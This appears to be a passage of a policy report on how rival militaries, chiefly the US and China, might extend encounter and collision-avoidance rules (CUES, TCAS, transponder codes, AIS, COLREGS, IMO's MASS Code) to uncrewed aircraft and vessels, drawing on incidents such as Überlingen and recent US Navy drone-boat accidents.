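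In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, raising the question of whether the code covered such drones. Huang's *China and US ‘need rules’ for underwater drone clashes* quotes Yan Yan, a maritime lawyer at the National Institute for South China Sea Studies, a Chinese government think tank. Yan considered the drones a legal grey area that the code did not yet cover, but said it "can add an appendix to include such objects". Margaret Kosal, a security expert at the Georgia Institute of Technology, also wanted the code to expand as navies adopted new technology. Within weeks of a seizure that had set their governments at odds, a Chinese and an American specialist thus both wanted to extend the code. Parameswaran's *Where Is Singapore’s New Underwater Naval Protocol?* describes later efforts to extend it underwater, which have centred on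 Singapore.

Besides traffic rules, Yan's appendix would have to settle whether an underwater drone counts as a naval ship. Under CUES, interfering with a naval ship infringes the sovereignty of the state that owns it. If the drone counts as one, a foreign crew that hauls it aboard has committed a serious act against another state, but if it is just an object, the crew may claim to have removed a hazard.

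Even where a text clearly covers a drone, many of the duties assume that somebody is aboard.

| Duty in the texts | What it assumes | What an uncrewed craft would need |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a radio call in English | A person who can listen and speak | A relay to an operator, or fixed messages that software can read and send |
| Judge the safe distance | An officer who can weigh seven factors, including the crew's training | A number for each type of encounter |
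| Avoid acts that others could misread | A commander who thinks about how a move will look | A list of banned moves in the software |
| Show two red lights after a breakdown | A crew that notices the fault | Sensors that detect the fault and switch on the lights |

The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents* notes that the air annex adds that "military aircrew should refrain from the use of uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", a rule that a drone meets by default.

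The breakdown signal, which looks like the easiest to transfer, doesn't fit a drone that has lost its control link. The drone may still have a working engine and rudder. If it showed two red lights, other ships would assume that it could not manoeuvre, and its software might turn it across their path. It needs its own status signal, meaning roughly "nobody is controlling me, and I will hold this course" or "I am going home".

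Another gap in the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) is that it covers only unplanned encounters, meaning those in which ships or aircraft meet casually or unexpectedly. A drone sent to follow a foreign carrier for a week does not meet it by chance. CUES leaves planned contact to procedures agreed between national commands, and rivals have seldom agreed on procedures for when one follows the other.

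### What happened after 2014

The rules did not stop dangerous encounters. In 2018 an American and a Chinese warship narrowly avoided a collision in the South China Sea. *China's air and maritime coercion*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, records that a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one in the Taiwan Strait on 3 June 2023. CNAS treats both encounters as breaches of the ordinary collision regulations and of the memorandum that was supposed to reinforce them.

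In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese forces had carried out more than 180 risky interceptions of American aircraft since the autumn of 2021. That was more than in the whole previous decade, according to an official report posted by the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one case in which a fighter sped at an American plane over the East China Sea and passed under its nose, so that the crew lost sight of it. US officials both counted the interceptions and judged which were risky. Without the number of flights, it is impossible to tell whether each flight had become more dangerous or there were simply more flights.

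The two militaries were barely talking at the time. They held an MMCA meeting in December 2021 and then none for over two years. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the region, said in October 2023 that he had spent two and a half years asking to speak to two Chinese theatre commanders and that neither had accepted.

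The dates don't quite fit the idea that the silence caused the interceptions. According to a Pentagon statement of December 2024, China had reduced risky interceptions of American aircraft since late 2023, though it continued unsafe manoeuvres near allied forces. The MMCA talks resumed only in April 2024. At a summit in San Francisco in late 2023, Xi had promised President Biden that he would reopen the military channels. Most likely, China's leaders decided to calm things down, and both the pilots and the negotiators followed. Admiral Samuel Paparo, Aquilino's designated successor, had likewise attributed the earlier rise to orders, saying he believed that Chinese forces had "been directed to be more aggressive" and had obeyed.

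If that is right, the memorandum restrains careless or over-eager pilots but has little effect on those following orders. It may still have prevented accidents, but the American count cannot show how many, because prevented accidents leave no record.

Contact since then has been steadier. Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says* reports that the MMCA groups met in April and November of both 2024 and 2025, although a trade dispute interrupted other military contacts in between. In 2026 they met in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. A separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The public statements on the 2026 MMCA meetings don't give the number of incidents,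 so it is hard to tell whether the improvement of 2024 has continued.

The revived talks have not yet faced the kind of crisis over Taiwan that ended the last series, but they have continued after a milder setback. In November 2024, after that year's last MMCA session, the Chinese military refused a meeting with the US secretary of defense. The working-level talks still went ahead the following April, though a new American administration had taken office by then.

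### Why the two sides want different things

The United States mainly wants to protect its sailors and pilots in what it regards as international waters. China wants its forces to be safe too, but it also wants foreign forces to stay out of the seas near its coast. The law of the sea gives a coastal state economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and China argues, as several other countries do, that its sovereign rights in this zone go beyond economic ones. An American officer would therefore consider a surveillance flight 50 miles off the Chinese coast lawful and see the only issue as how close the Chinese fighter comes, while a Chinese officer would say the problem started with the flight itself.

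A rule that keeps the fighter at a distance addresses the American complaint but not the Chinese one. It also makes the flights less risky for Washington to continue. Paparo, an American admiral, thinks Beijing creates tense situations in the hope that American forces will leave. If so, the danger is useful to China, and accepting a safety rule would mean giving up leverage for nothing in return. China has that incentive whether or not he is right about Beijing's orders.

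Chinese writers object to the United States setting the rules on its own. SCSPI's *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, an article on a Chinese think tank's site, accuses the United States of interpreting the law of the sea to suit itself and backing that interpretation with naval patrols. The article particularly criticizes the latest American handbook on naval law, which covers uncrewed and autonomous systems. Beijing would be suspicious of a drone proposal based on this handbook before anyone had discussed its contents.

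China sees benefits in the rules. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, Zhou (2015), an honorary fellow of the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, welcomed the memorandum for in some way putting the two militaries on an equal footing, although China's lagged well behind. Pedrozo thought the Soviet Navy had gained similar standing from INCSEA. More recently, the military commentator Song Zhongping told Global Times that both sides needed to refine the rules regularly because an accident between them could have wide effects. After the Honolulu meeting, the Chinese navy said the two sides had agreed that good communication helps frontline troops act more professionally, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*.

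The larger difference is over whether good relations or safety talks should come first. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) says the purpose of the Shanghai meeting was to carry out the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state". U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) described the Honolulu session as "discussions between operators" about reducing unsafe encounters. In the Chinese view, safety talks result from good relations, so it makes sense to stop them when relations sour. American officials see the talks as most valuable then. Like CNAS, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) says China treats military contacts as a reward, but it also acknowledges that Beijing values working-level meetings as a way to gauge American intentions.

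Verification raises the same disagreement. American negotiators usually hope that verification will create trust, but CNAS, drawing on the scholar Tong Zhao, reports that China tends to want trust first. Chinese officials also suspect that inspections favour the stronger side, which learns more than it reveals, and some Chinese experts believe that Washington misused arms-control inspections to gain access to Soviet society. They prefer multilateral checks to bilateral ones. CUES fits these preferences fairly well because it is multilateral and involves no inspections. Rules on how drones behave could be similar, since a ship can measure a drone's distance without anyone inspecting the drone.

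The U.S. Naval Institute article offers two further explanations for why these arrangements have held up less well than INCSEA. The first is publicity. American and Soviet officers dealt with violations in private, and one Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and would be punished. The Pentagon now releases video, and a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit to bad flying once the footage is public. The second is that defence ministries signed the Chinese agreements, whereas INCSEA bound governments, so the article proposes a new accord at a higher level. The argument about publicity is more convincing, because Xi himself announced the 2014 memorandum and Chinese officers can hardly have thought that it lacked his approval.

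China's border agreements with India show that such rules can partly survive a collapse in relations. They did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but their limits on weapons may have made the fighting less deadly. Since then, both sides have regularly broken the agreements, and some Indians consider them nearly meaningless. CNAS warns that one violation tends to weaken respect for the rest. But the limit on weapons was easier to check than a "safe distance", because any soldier could see whether the man in front of him was holding a rifle.

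## Aircraft transponders and automatic collision avoidance

Aircraft from hostile states already use a common protocol to avoid colliding with each other. If an American airliner and a North Korean one with the standard equipment were on a collision course, their onboard devices would exchange messages to determine which should climb and which should descend, without the pilots having to speak to each other.

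The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards for transponders and automatic collision avoidance. Representatives of 192 states attended its assembly in autumn 2025, according to ICAO's *Review Outcomes of 42nd Session of the Assembly* (2026). ICAO's list of papers for one of its technical meetings includes a North Korean paper on a new surveillance system around Pyongyang and several American papers on aircraft transmitters. Governments that agree on little else can agree on these standards because no airline gains from a collision, which makes the problem close to a pure coordination game. But ICAO's founding convention covers only civil aircraft, and armed forces largely decide for themselves how far to follow its standards.

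### How two aircraft settle on a manoeuvre

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of controllers on the ground. In a booklet on its design, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, traces the system to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Engineers first tried devices that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. These proved impractical, largely because two aircraft need a reliable link to make sure they don't dodge the same way. Later designs did well in staged encounters but would have raised too many false alarms near busy airports. They also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment.

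The collision avoidance system that succeeded relied on transponders, the radios that aircraft use to answer air traffic control radar. Airlines, armed forces and many private owners already had them, so an airline that installed the new system immediately gained protection against most traffic, even if nobody else bought it. A standard for uncrewed craft would spread more easily if it also protected early adopters before others joined, for instance by using radio channels that warships already monitor.

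TCAS sends an interrogation at 1030 megahertz, and nearby transponders reply at 1090. From the replies it works out each aircraft's distance, bearing and altitude. A modern transponder also transmits its own unique address every second, so TCAS can interrogate one aircraft at a time. It then estimates how long the two aircraft have until they are closest, a quantity engineers call tau:

tau (seconds) = 3600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

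TCAS times its alerts using tau, the distance between two aircraft divided by their closing speed. At cruising altitude, it warns crews of traffic when tau falls to 48 seconds and instructs them to manoeuvre at 35 seconds, provided the aircraft are also close in altitude or soon will be. For two jets approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots, these alerts come at 12 and 8.75 nautical miles. Tau alone would trigger alerts too late for aircraft that drift together slowly. At a closing speed of 36 knots, they would be only a third of a mile apart when tau reached 35 seconds. TCAS therefore also uses a fixed distance limit, 1.1 miles at that altitude, which applies regardless of closing speed.

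To choose the manoeuvre, TCAS projects the other aircraft's path and compares the results of climbing and descending, assuming its own pilot takes five seconds to react. It normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. If it picks a climb, it sends a message that rules out a climb for the other aircraft, whose own TCAS then chooses a descent and works out how steep it must be. Usually one device detects the danger slightly earlier and chooses first. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice.

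Automatic collision avoidance between aircraft requires only minimal interoperability. Each aircraft sends a message that rules out one direction, up or down, for the other, and reveals nothing about its own mission or sensors. If both choose the same direction, an arbitrary rule decides which one changes. Crews accept this because they don't mind whether they climb or descend. An arbitrary rule would not work in disputed waters, where each side cares who gives way.

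The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS reduces near collisions to less than a tenth of the number that would occur without it, although it also causes a few. It depends on the other aircraft reporting its altitude correctly and not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the instruction. It offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots and a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people to Barcelona were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both aircraft had TCAS. The Zurich controller responsible for them was working alone while a colleague rested, and noticed the conflict too late. Germany's BFU reconstructed what followed to the second in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

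| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instruction: descend. The crew obeys | TCAS instruction: climb. The crew starts to descend |
| 29 | | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS instruction: descend faster | |
| 13 | The crew reports its descent to Zurich | |
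| 8 | | TCAS instruction: climb faster |

A Russian copilot pointed out the instruction to climb. The captain replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The pilot at the controls then pulled back, and the descent briefly stopped getting steeper, but he pushed forward again when the controller repeated himself. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the air traffic controller. Either source of instructions alone would probably have kept them apart. The Tupolev would have climbed if both crews had followed TCAS. Without TCAS on either aircraft, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

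The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent as the immediate causes. It also found that the published rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so they did not make clear to the Russian crew which instruction took priority. The FAA now tells pilots to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicts with it. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, ranks TCAS above everything except fundamentals such as not hitting the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The software took longer to change. A 2001 near miss in Japan had also involved a pilot manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction, but the standard that lets TCAS recognise this situation and reverse its instructions came only in 2008.

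Rival forces would have to settle the same question of precedence. A patrol drone that turns to starboard, as the rule requires, is safe only if no officer on the other side orders his own craft to do something else. Military chains of command exist partly to allow such orders. A commander who wants to keep that power could at least have his craft signal that it is no longer following the rule.

### Uncrewed aircraft and the lost-link code

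ACAS Xu is the version of the system for uncrewed aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, published its technical standard as *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), which runs to 1,935 pages and is still current. The European counterpart is EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. I*. ACAS Xu can work with many kinds of sensor, including radar, so it doesn't have to rely on the other aircraft's transponder. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Sense and Avoid Technology for RPAs* reports that the maker of the Reaper drone tested an early collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft on a Predator B.

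Getting such systems into everyday service is taking longer. New FAA equipment standards took effect on 26 February 2026 and include a class of radar meant to support ACAS Xu, according to Unmanned Airspace. By April, Reliable Robotics had finished FAA-contracted flights around airports with a system from the same family. The results will inform standards still being written, according to AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing*. ICAO's expert panel on remotely piloted aircraft approved its last package of rules in March 2026, but a proposal would postpone the main part on international operations until November 2030.

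Part of that package concerns military interception, which Diotalevi (2026), who represents air traffic controllers on the panel, covers in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*. The existing procedure relies heavily on visual signals between pilots, and a drone has nobody aboard to see them. A drone's avoidance system also stays on after the drone loses its command and control (C2) link, and may turn it away from any aircraft that comes close, including a fighter with its transponder off. The fighter pilot could easily mistake this for an attempt to escape. The panel wants states to warn their pilots about this behavior, and has added the phrase "LOST C2 LINK" to the radio vocabulary for interceptions in which the two sides share no language.

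The transponder can already send the same message without a voice. Pilots set a four-digit code on it to report certain emergencies: 7500 for a hijacking, 7600 for radio failure and 7700 for a general emergency. Since 26 November 2026 the worldwide standards have included 7400, for a remotely piloted aircraft that has lost its control link. CAAF's *Adoption of Amendment 92 to Annex 10, Vol IV* (2026), a notice from Fiji's regulator, summarises the change. The United States had introduced the code in 2016 and Britain in May 2026.

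The older codes would have misled people. As Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* explains, 7600 implies a pilot who can still see and steer but cannot talk. A drone that has lost its link has no pilot in control, but it may be flying steadily along a programmed route, so 7700 would be too alarming. The *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020), which asked ICAO to adopt 7400, also argues that a separate code makes it possible to report when the situation worsens, for instance if the engine fails too. Not every military drone followed the American change. The FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016) warned controllers that the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, would keep sending 7600.

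When a drone in Britain transmits the lost-link code, A7400, its label flashes "LST LNK" on the controller's screen, and the controller consults the route that the operator described before the flight. The UK CAA's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026) requires controllers to treat a drone that leaves this route as an unknown aircraft, and to regard the code itself as "unvalidated and unverified". The code is therefore useful mainly to someone who already knows the route. A rival navy would not know the route, so it would need either a signal that includes the drone's intended course or a standard behaviour for every drone that loses its link. The UK CAA notes that ICAO is working on a common procedure.

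Aircraft can also broadcast their positions without being interrogated, using a system called ADS-B. The position usually comes from satellite navigation, and anyone with a receiver can pick up the broadcast. Ships have a similar system called AIS. The newest version of ADS-B can also indicate a lost control link, though much of the new equipment is optional. Some TCAS units use ADS-B broadcasts to reduce the number of interrogations they send, but they still check the reported positions. They interrogate a distant aircraft once a minute and a closer one every ten seconds. Once a collision becomes possible, they rely only on their own interrogations. These interrogations cannot verify that an aircraft has lost its control link.

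### Friend or foe

Armed forces use an encrypted form of the same exchange, called identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar or missile battery sends a coded challenge, and a friendly aircraft answers with the right code. Rivals cannot share the keys, because an aircraft with the other side's keys could fly past that side's air defences as a friend. IFF also can't identify an aircraft that doesn't reply, which may be an enemy, a neutral or a friend with a broken radio.

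During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which are built to shoot down missiles and aircraft, targeted friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy fighter, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

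A Royal Air Force inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF had failed without anyone noticing, according to FlightGlobal. The Patriot battery's crew was cut off from the wider network because some of its communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, and the system misclassified the aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, examined all three incidents. It called Patriot's performance against missiles a "substantial success", SpaceNews reports, but found that the military had long known about the IFF problems and had not corrected them. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as calling the fault "not exactly a surprise".

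These allied forces shared codes and a plan but still killed three of their own airmen. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the Board attributed the incidents partly to the difficulty of picking out a single incoming missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft. When nearly everything in the sky is harmless, even a small error rate can produce many false alarms for each real attack.

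### What a signal is worth

The same arithmetic applies to a drone that comes too close. In an invented example, 80 of 1,000 close approaches by uncrewed craft are hostile and the other 920 are malfunctions. Without any signal, an officer knows only that a given craft has an 8 per cent chance of being hostile. The example also assumes that 80 per cent of malfunctioning craft send a "lost control" signal and that 5 per cent of hostile craft fake it.

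| | Sends the signal | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctioning craft | 736 | 184 |
| Hostile craft | 4 | 76 |
| Total | 740 | 260 |
| Share that is hostile | 0.5% | 29% |

An officer who receives the signal can be fairly relaxed, because only 4 of the 740 craft that send it are hostile. But if attackers fake it as often as malfunctioning craft send it, 80 per cent of the time, then 64 of the 800 craft sending it are hostile. That is 8 per cent, the same as the officer's estimate before receiving the signal. Sending a false signal that looks genuine is called *spoofing*, and here it makes the signal worthless without any jamming or code-breaking. Attackers gain most by faking a signal that officers have learned to trust, so the danger grows as the signal proves reliable.

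A working signal also makes silence stronger evidence of hostility. Before the signal existed, a silent craft had an 8 per cent chance of being hostile. With the signal, the chance is 29 per cent. Yet 184 of the 260 silent craft are malfunctioning, so an officer who fired at all of them would be wrong about seven times out of ten. Some would be silent because the fault had also cut power to the transmitter, and others because their navy had never installed one.

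A silent craft looks more suspicious as more craft adopt the signal. If only 40 per cent of malfunctioning craft sent it, 76 of 628 silent craft, or 12 per cent, would be hostile. Under an agreement, suspicion of craft without the signal would therefore be greatest when nearly all others had adopted it, so the agreement would need to state that silence alone is no evidence of an attack.

### Authentication and its limits

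Authentication, a way to prove who sent a message, could stop some of the spoofing. Digital signatures can do this without requiring rivals to share a secret, as IFF does. Each navy keeps a private key for signing messages and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check them. A third party could then not imitate a Chinese or American drone to provoke a clash. A time stamp inside the signed message would let receivers reject a genuine signal that someone had recorded and played back later.

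ICAO already requires authentication and protection against replayed messages on the control link between a pilot and a drone, according to a document published by the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. These measures make it harder for an outsider to take over the drone, but they do not protect the 7400 code, which any transponder can send.

A signature cannot show that a message is true. A navy could disguise an attack as a malfunction by signing "lost control" with its own genuine key. The 80 hostile craft in the example above belong to the rival, so authentication would not stop any of them from sending a false signal. It would help afterwards, because the navy could not deny having sent the message, and its officers might have to explain it at a review meeting like INCSEA's. That would deter a state that planned to go on dealing with its rival, but not one that had decided to start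 a war. During the encounter, a ship's crew can partly check the signal against the drone's behaviour. If a drone signals that it is flying home but then follows a destroyer through three turns, either the signal is a deception or the drone is badly broken, and the destroyer's captain has reason to keep his distance either way.

Military crews often don't want to broadcast. The FAA's *Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, part of its rules for controllers, lets operators fly with ADS-B switched off if the agency's security office approves, and forbids controllers to tell those crews that the transmitter seems faulty. The obvious reason, though the rules don't state it, is that a broadcast reveals an aircraft's position. Flightradar24 gives free receivers to volunteers and publishes what they pick up, so tracking an aircraft this way doesn't require an intelligence service. A surveillance drone's broadcast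 near a hostile coast could reveal its patrol and help the other side target it. If the operator also switches off the transponder, TCAS cannot detect the drone.

As a compromise, a drone could stay silent on patrol and transmit only after it loses its link, roughly as in later proposals for a loss-of-control signal. This would keep ordinary patrols hidden, but it would also reveal that nobody was controlling the drone just when a rival could most easily seize it. After China took the American underwater drone in 2016, a navy might well prefer to let its lost craft drift home in silence, even at a higher risk that somebody shoots at it.

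## Collision rules for ships and the new code for autonomous vessels

Ships have no equivalent of TCAS to coordinate which way each should turn when two are about to collide. Each captain looks at the ships' positions, works out what the rules require, and trusts the other captain to reach a compatible answer. Those rules are the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972 (COLREGS). They bind every vessel on the high seas, including warships, and the US–Soviet and US–Chinese naval agreements both build on them. Rival navies therefore already share a standard for avoiding collisions, but it was written for people and leaves much to their judgement.

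### Who gives way

When two ships under power meet head-on, meaning on opposite or nearly opposite courses, both must turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side. If their courses cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way and should avoid passing in front. A ship that overtakes another keeps clear of it. Of these rules, only the one on overtaking includes an angle. It applies to a ship approaching from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side. The head-on rule instead lists signs, such as seeing both of the other ship's sidelights at night, and a captain who is in doubt must assume that the meeting is head-on.

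The ship with priority also has a duty to hold its course and speed so that the other ship can plan around it. It may act once the other is clearly failing to give way, and it must act when the other can no longer prevent the collision alone. A ship that gives way should do so early and by a wide margin, because another captain may not notice a series of small turns.

All this applies only while one ship can see the other by eye. In fog, neither ship has the right to hold its course. A drone that navigates by radar therefore needs a way to judge whether a human lookout would see the other ship, and two manufacturers may well judge this differently.

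COLREGS also include a code of whistle signals. One short blast means "I am altering my course to starboard", and two mean a turn to port. Five or more mean that the other ship's intentions are unclear or that it isn't doing enough to avoid a collision. A drone with a horn and a microphone could use this code with any ship, though a whistle carries only half a mile to two miles, depending on the ship's size.

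A vessel is "not under command" when an exceptional circumstance, such as a jammed rudder, leaves it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require. It shows two red lights, which CUES also prescribes. These lights do not suit a drone that has lost its link but can still avoid traffic, though a navy might be tempted to show them anyway because they oblige other vessels under power to keep clear.

Every vessel must also keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* that radar now counts as a way of seeing and a loudspeaker as a way of hearing, so a remote operator with good sensors could reasonably serve as the lookout. But courts have held that relying too much on technology is not good seamanship, and Fletcher and colleagues expect them to judge a drone by the same standard as a crewed ship.

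Under one clause, obeying the collision rules does not excuse anyone who neglects the precautions of ordinary seamanship, and captains may have to depart from the rules to escape immediate danger. Programmers in two rival navies may disagree about when an autonomous vessel should break the rules.

### What a program calculates

A collision-avoidance program works in roughly the same order as a watch officer. It finds nearby craft, predicts how close each will come, decides which rule applies, and picks a manoeuvre. The prediction uses two quantities, the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) and the distance at that point (DCPA). Let **r** be the other craft's position relative to one's own, in nautical miles, and **v** its velocity minus one's own, in knots. Then:

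TCPA (hours) = −(**r** · **v**) ÷ |**v**|²

DCPA (nautical miles) = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|

Suppose craft A is heading north at 20 knots and craft B, two miles due north of it, is heading south at 20 knots. Then **r** is (0, 2) and **v** is (0, −40). Their dot product is −80 and |**v**|² is 1,600, so TCPA is 0.05 hours, or three minutes, and DCPA is zero. The craft will collide unless at least one of them turns. The table shows what happens if one or both immediately turn by 30 degrees, ignoring the time a real craft needs to complete the turn.

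| A | B | Closest distance | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course | Holds course | 0 | 3 min 0 s |
| Turns to starboard | Turns to starboard | 1 mile | 2 min 36 s |
| Turns to starboard | Holds course | 0.52 miles | 3 min 0 s |
| Turns to starboard | Turns to port | 0 | 3 min 28 s |

If both programs classify the meeting as head-on, the craft pass a mile apart. If B's program classifies it as a crossing with A to port, B holds its course, as the crossing rule would require, and they pass about half a mile apart. B's program might instead turn the craft to port to widen the gap if it calculated that A was slightly to starboard. The two would then still collide, 28 seconds later than if neither had turned.

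Two programs can also create a danger where none existed. Suppose ships A and B are on opposite courses and would pass starboard to starboard, half a mile apart. A's program treats 0.4 miles as a safe distance and does nothing. B's program requires a full mile, so it treats the meeting as head-on and turns 30 degrees to starboard, across A's path. The closest distance falls from half a mile to about 64 metres. If both had turned, it would have been 0.57 miles. Either program's choice is defensible under COLREGS, which set no distance for a safe pass. A's program would recalculate once it detected the turn, so a collision would probably also require slow sensors or a slow rudder.

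Experienced crews have collided in much the same way. Fifty-one people died when the liners Andrea Doria and Stockholm collided near Nantucket on 25 July 1956. The Andrea Doria had steered to port to widen a starboard-to-starboard pass, while the Stockholm had turned to starboard to widen a port-to-port one.

Timing can also go wrong. Suppose two craft are on crossing courses at 20 knots, each two miles from the point where they would meet. The one that must give way plans to halve its speed three minutes before they would collide, which would let the other pass 0.45 miles away. But the other's program stops waiting at four minutes and halves its own speed first. If the first craft still carries out its plan, the two pass about 220 metres apart. The rules allow a ship with priority to act once the other is clearly failing to give way, but they don't give a number of minutes. Two officers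 could sort this out by radio, but programs from rival navies could do so only if both navies had used the same thresholds or agreed on a message.

### AIS

Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast some of the information a program needs. A ship under way transmits its position, course, speed, heading and rate of turn on two VHF radio channels every few seconds, and its name and identity number every six minutes. In the half-mile pass example, A could learn of B's turn sooner from AIS than from its own radar, which has to track B for some time before it shows the turn.

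AIS messages also include a navigational status, such as "at anchor" or "not under command". Some of the field's sixteen possible values are unused, so one could indicate a lost control link, as a dedicated transponder code already does in aviation. However, both the status and the position can be spoofed. A successor to AIS called VDES can authenticate the sender. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports that regulators have accepted VDES as an alternative to AIS, with new rules expected to take effect on 1 January 2028.

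Larger merchant ships and passenger ships must carry AIS, but warships are exempt. Navies use other ships' broadcasts to tell merchant traffic from everything else, and switch their own transmitters on or off as the mission requires. After two American destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017, killing 17 sailors, the US Navy told its ships to broadcast more often in busy waters.

### Is a drone boat a vessel?

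COLREGS apply to vessels, and lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed craft is one. The regulations define a vessel as any watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". This definition doesn't require a crew, but one could argue that a drone carrying only its own sensors doesn't meet it because it transports nothing. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses "ship" and "vessel" interchangeably and defines neither.

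Fletcher and colleagues found that Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States all treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels at least some of the time. Britain registered 23 of them in 2021. In a 2002 case about an uncrewed submersible, a Canadian federal court ruled that a vessel needs no crew on board. Fletcher and colleagues doubt that this practice establishes a rule of customary law, and the five countries are close allies. Russia seems to take a similar view of merchant ships, since it has reported to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, on autonomous ships sailing under its flag.

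An uncrewed craft can be a vessel but not a warship, because the usual definition of a warship requires a crew. If a drone boat is a vessel, it must follow COLREGS, and other states owe it "due regard" and may not simply seize it. The United States also claims sovereign immunity for state-owned ships on non-commercial government service, which would include its naval drones. It holds that an uncrewed ship still has a duty to help people in distress, while other states argue that such a ship is excused because it cannot help. If a drone struck a fishing boat at night and continued its patrol, the drone's owner might argue that nobody was aboard to help, but the fishermen's government would probably take the failure to stop as contempt.

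States that benefit from gaps in maritime law may be slow to close them. In *Caught in the Undertow*, a study for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Baker (2025) hypothesizes that these gaps let a state use uncrewed craft to harass a rival with few legal consequences, and that escalation becomes more likely if that state misjudges what the rival will tolerate. Baker concedes that uncrewed craft do not necessarily make such contests worse.

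### Accidents in American tests

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash. Saronic made one of the boats and its rival BlackSea Technologies made the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the crash as apparently the first high-profile accidental collision between two drone vessels.

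A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical help. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but would not say whether a person or a fault had sent it. According to a press account quoted in *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, a post on the blog Isegoria, the autonomy software switched itself on and tried to keep the drone 80 metres from every object around it, including the boat towing it. The Navy has not confirmed this. If it is true, the software was applying a minimum-distance rule, of the kind that rivals might one day agree on, in a situation nobody had set it up to handle.

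Reuters quotes a person with direct knowledge of both accidents who blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. Two accidents are weak evidence of how often such boats fail, and tests are meant to find faults. But these boats belonged to one navy and were in a test it had planned, watched by officials who wanted both to succeed. Boats from two rival navies would have none of those advantages.

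The Navy has continued to buy uncrewed vessels. In September 2026 it announced contracts with three firms for 30 medium-sized ones at around $40 million each (Ceder, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*, 2026). A month later, one of its drone boats was on a first deployment (Seck, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, 2026).

### The code for autonomous ships

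IMO has spent nearly a decade on rules for merchant ships that operate with a small crew or none. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted them as the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The code, which has applied since 1 July 2026, is voluntary and covers only cargo ships. It exempts warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service.

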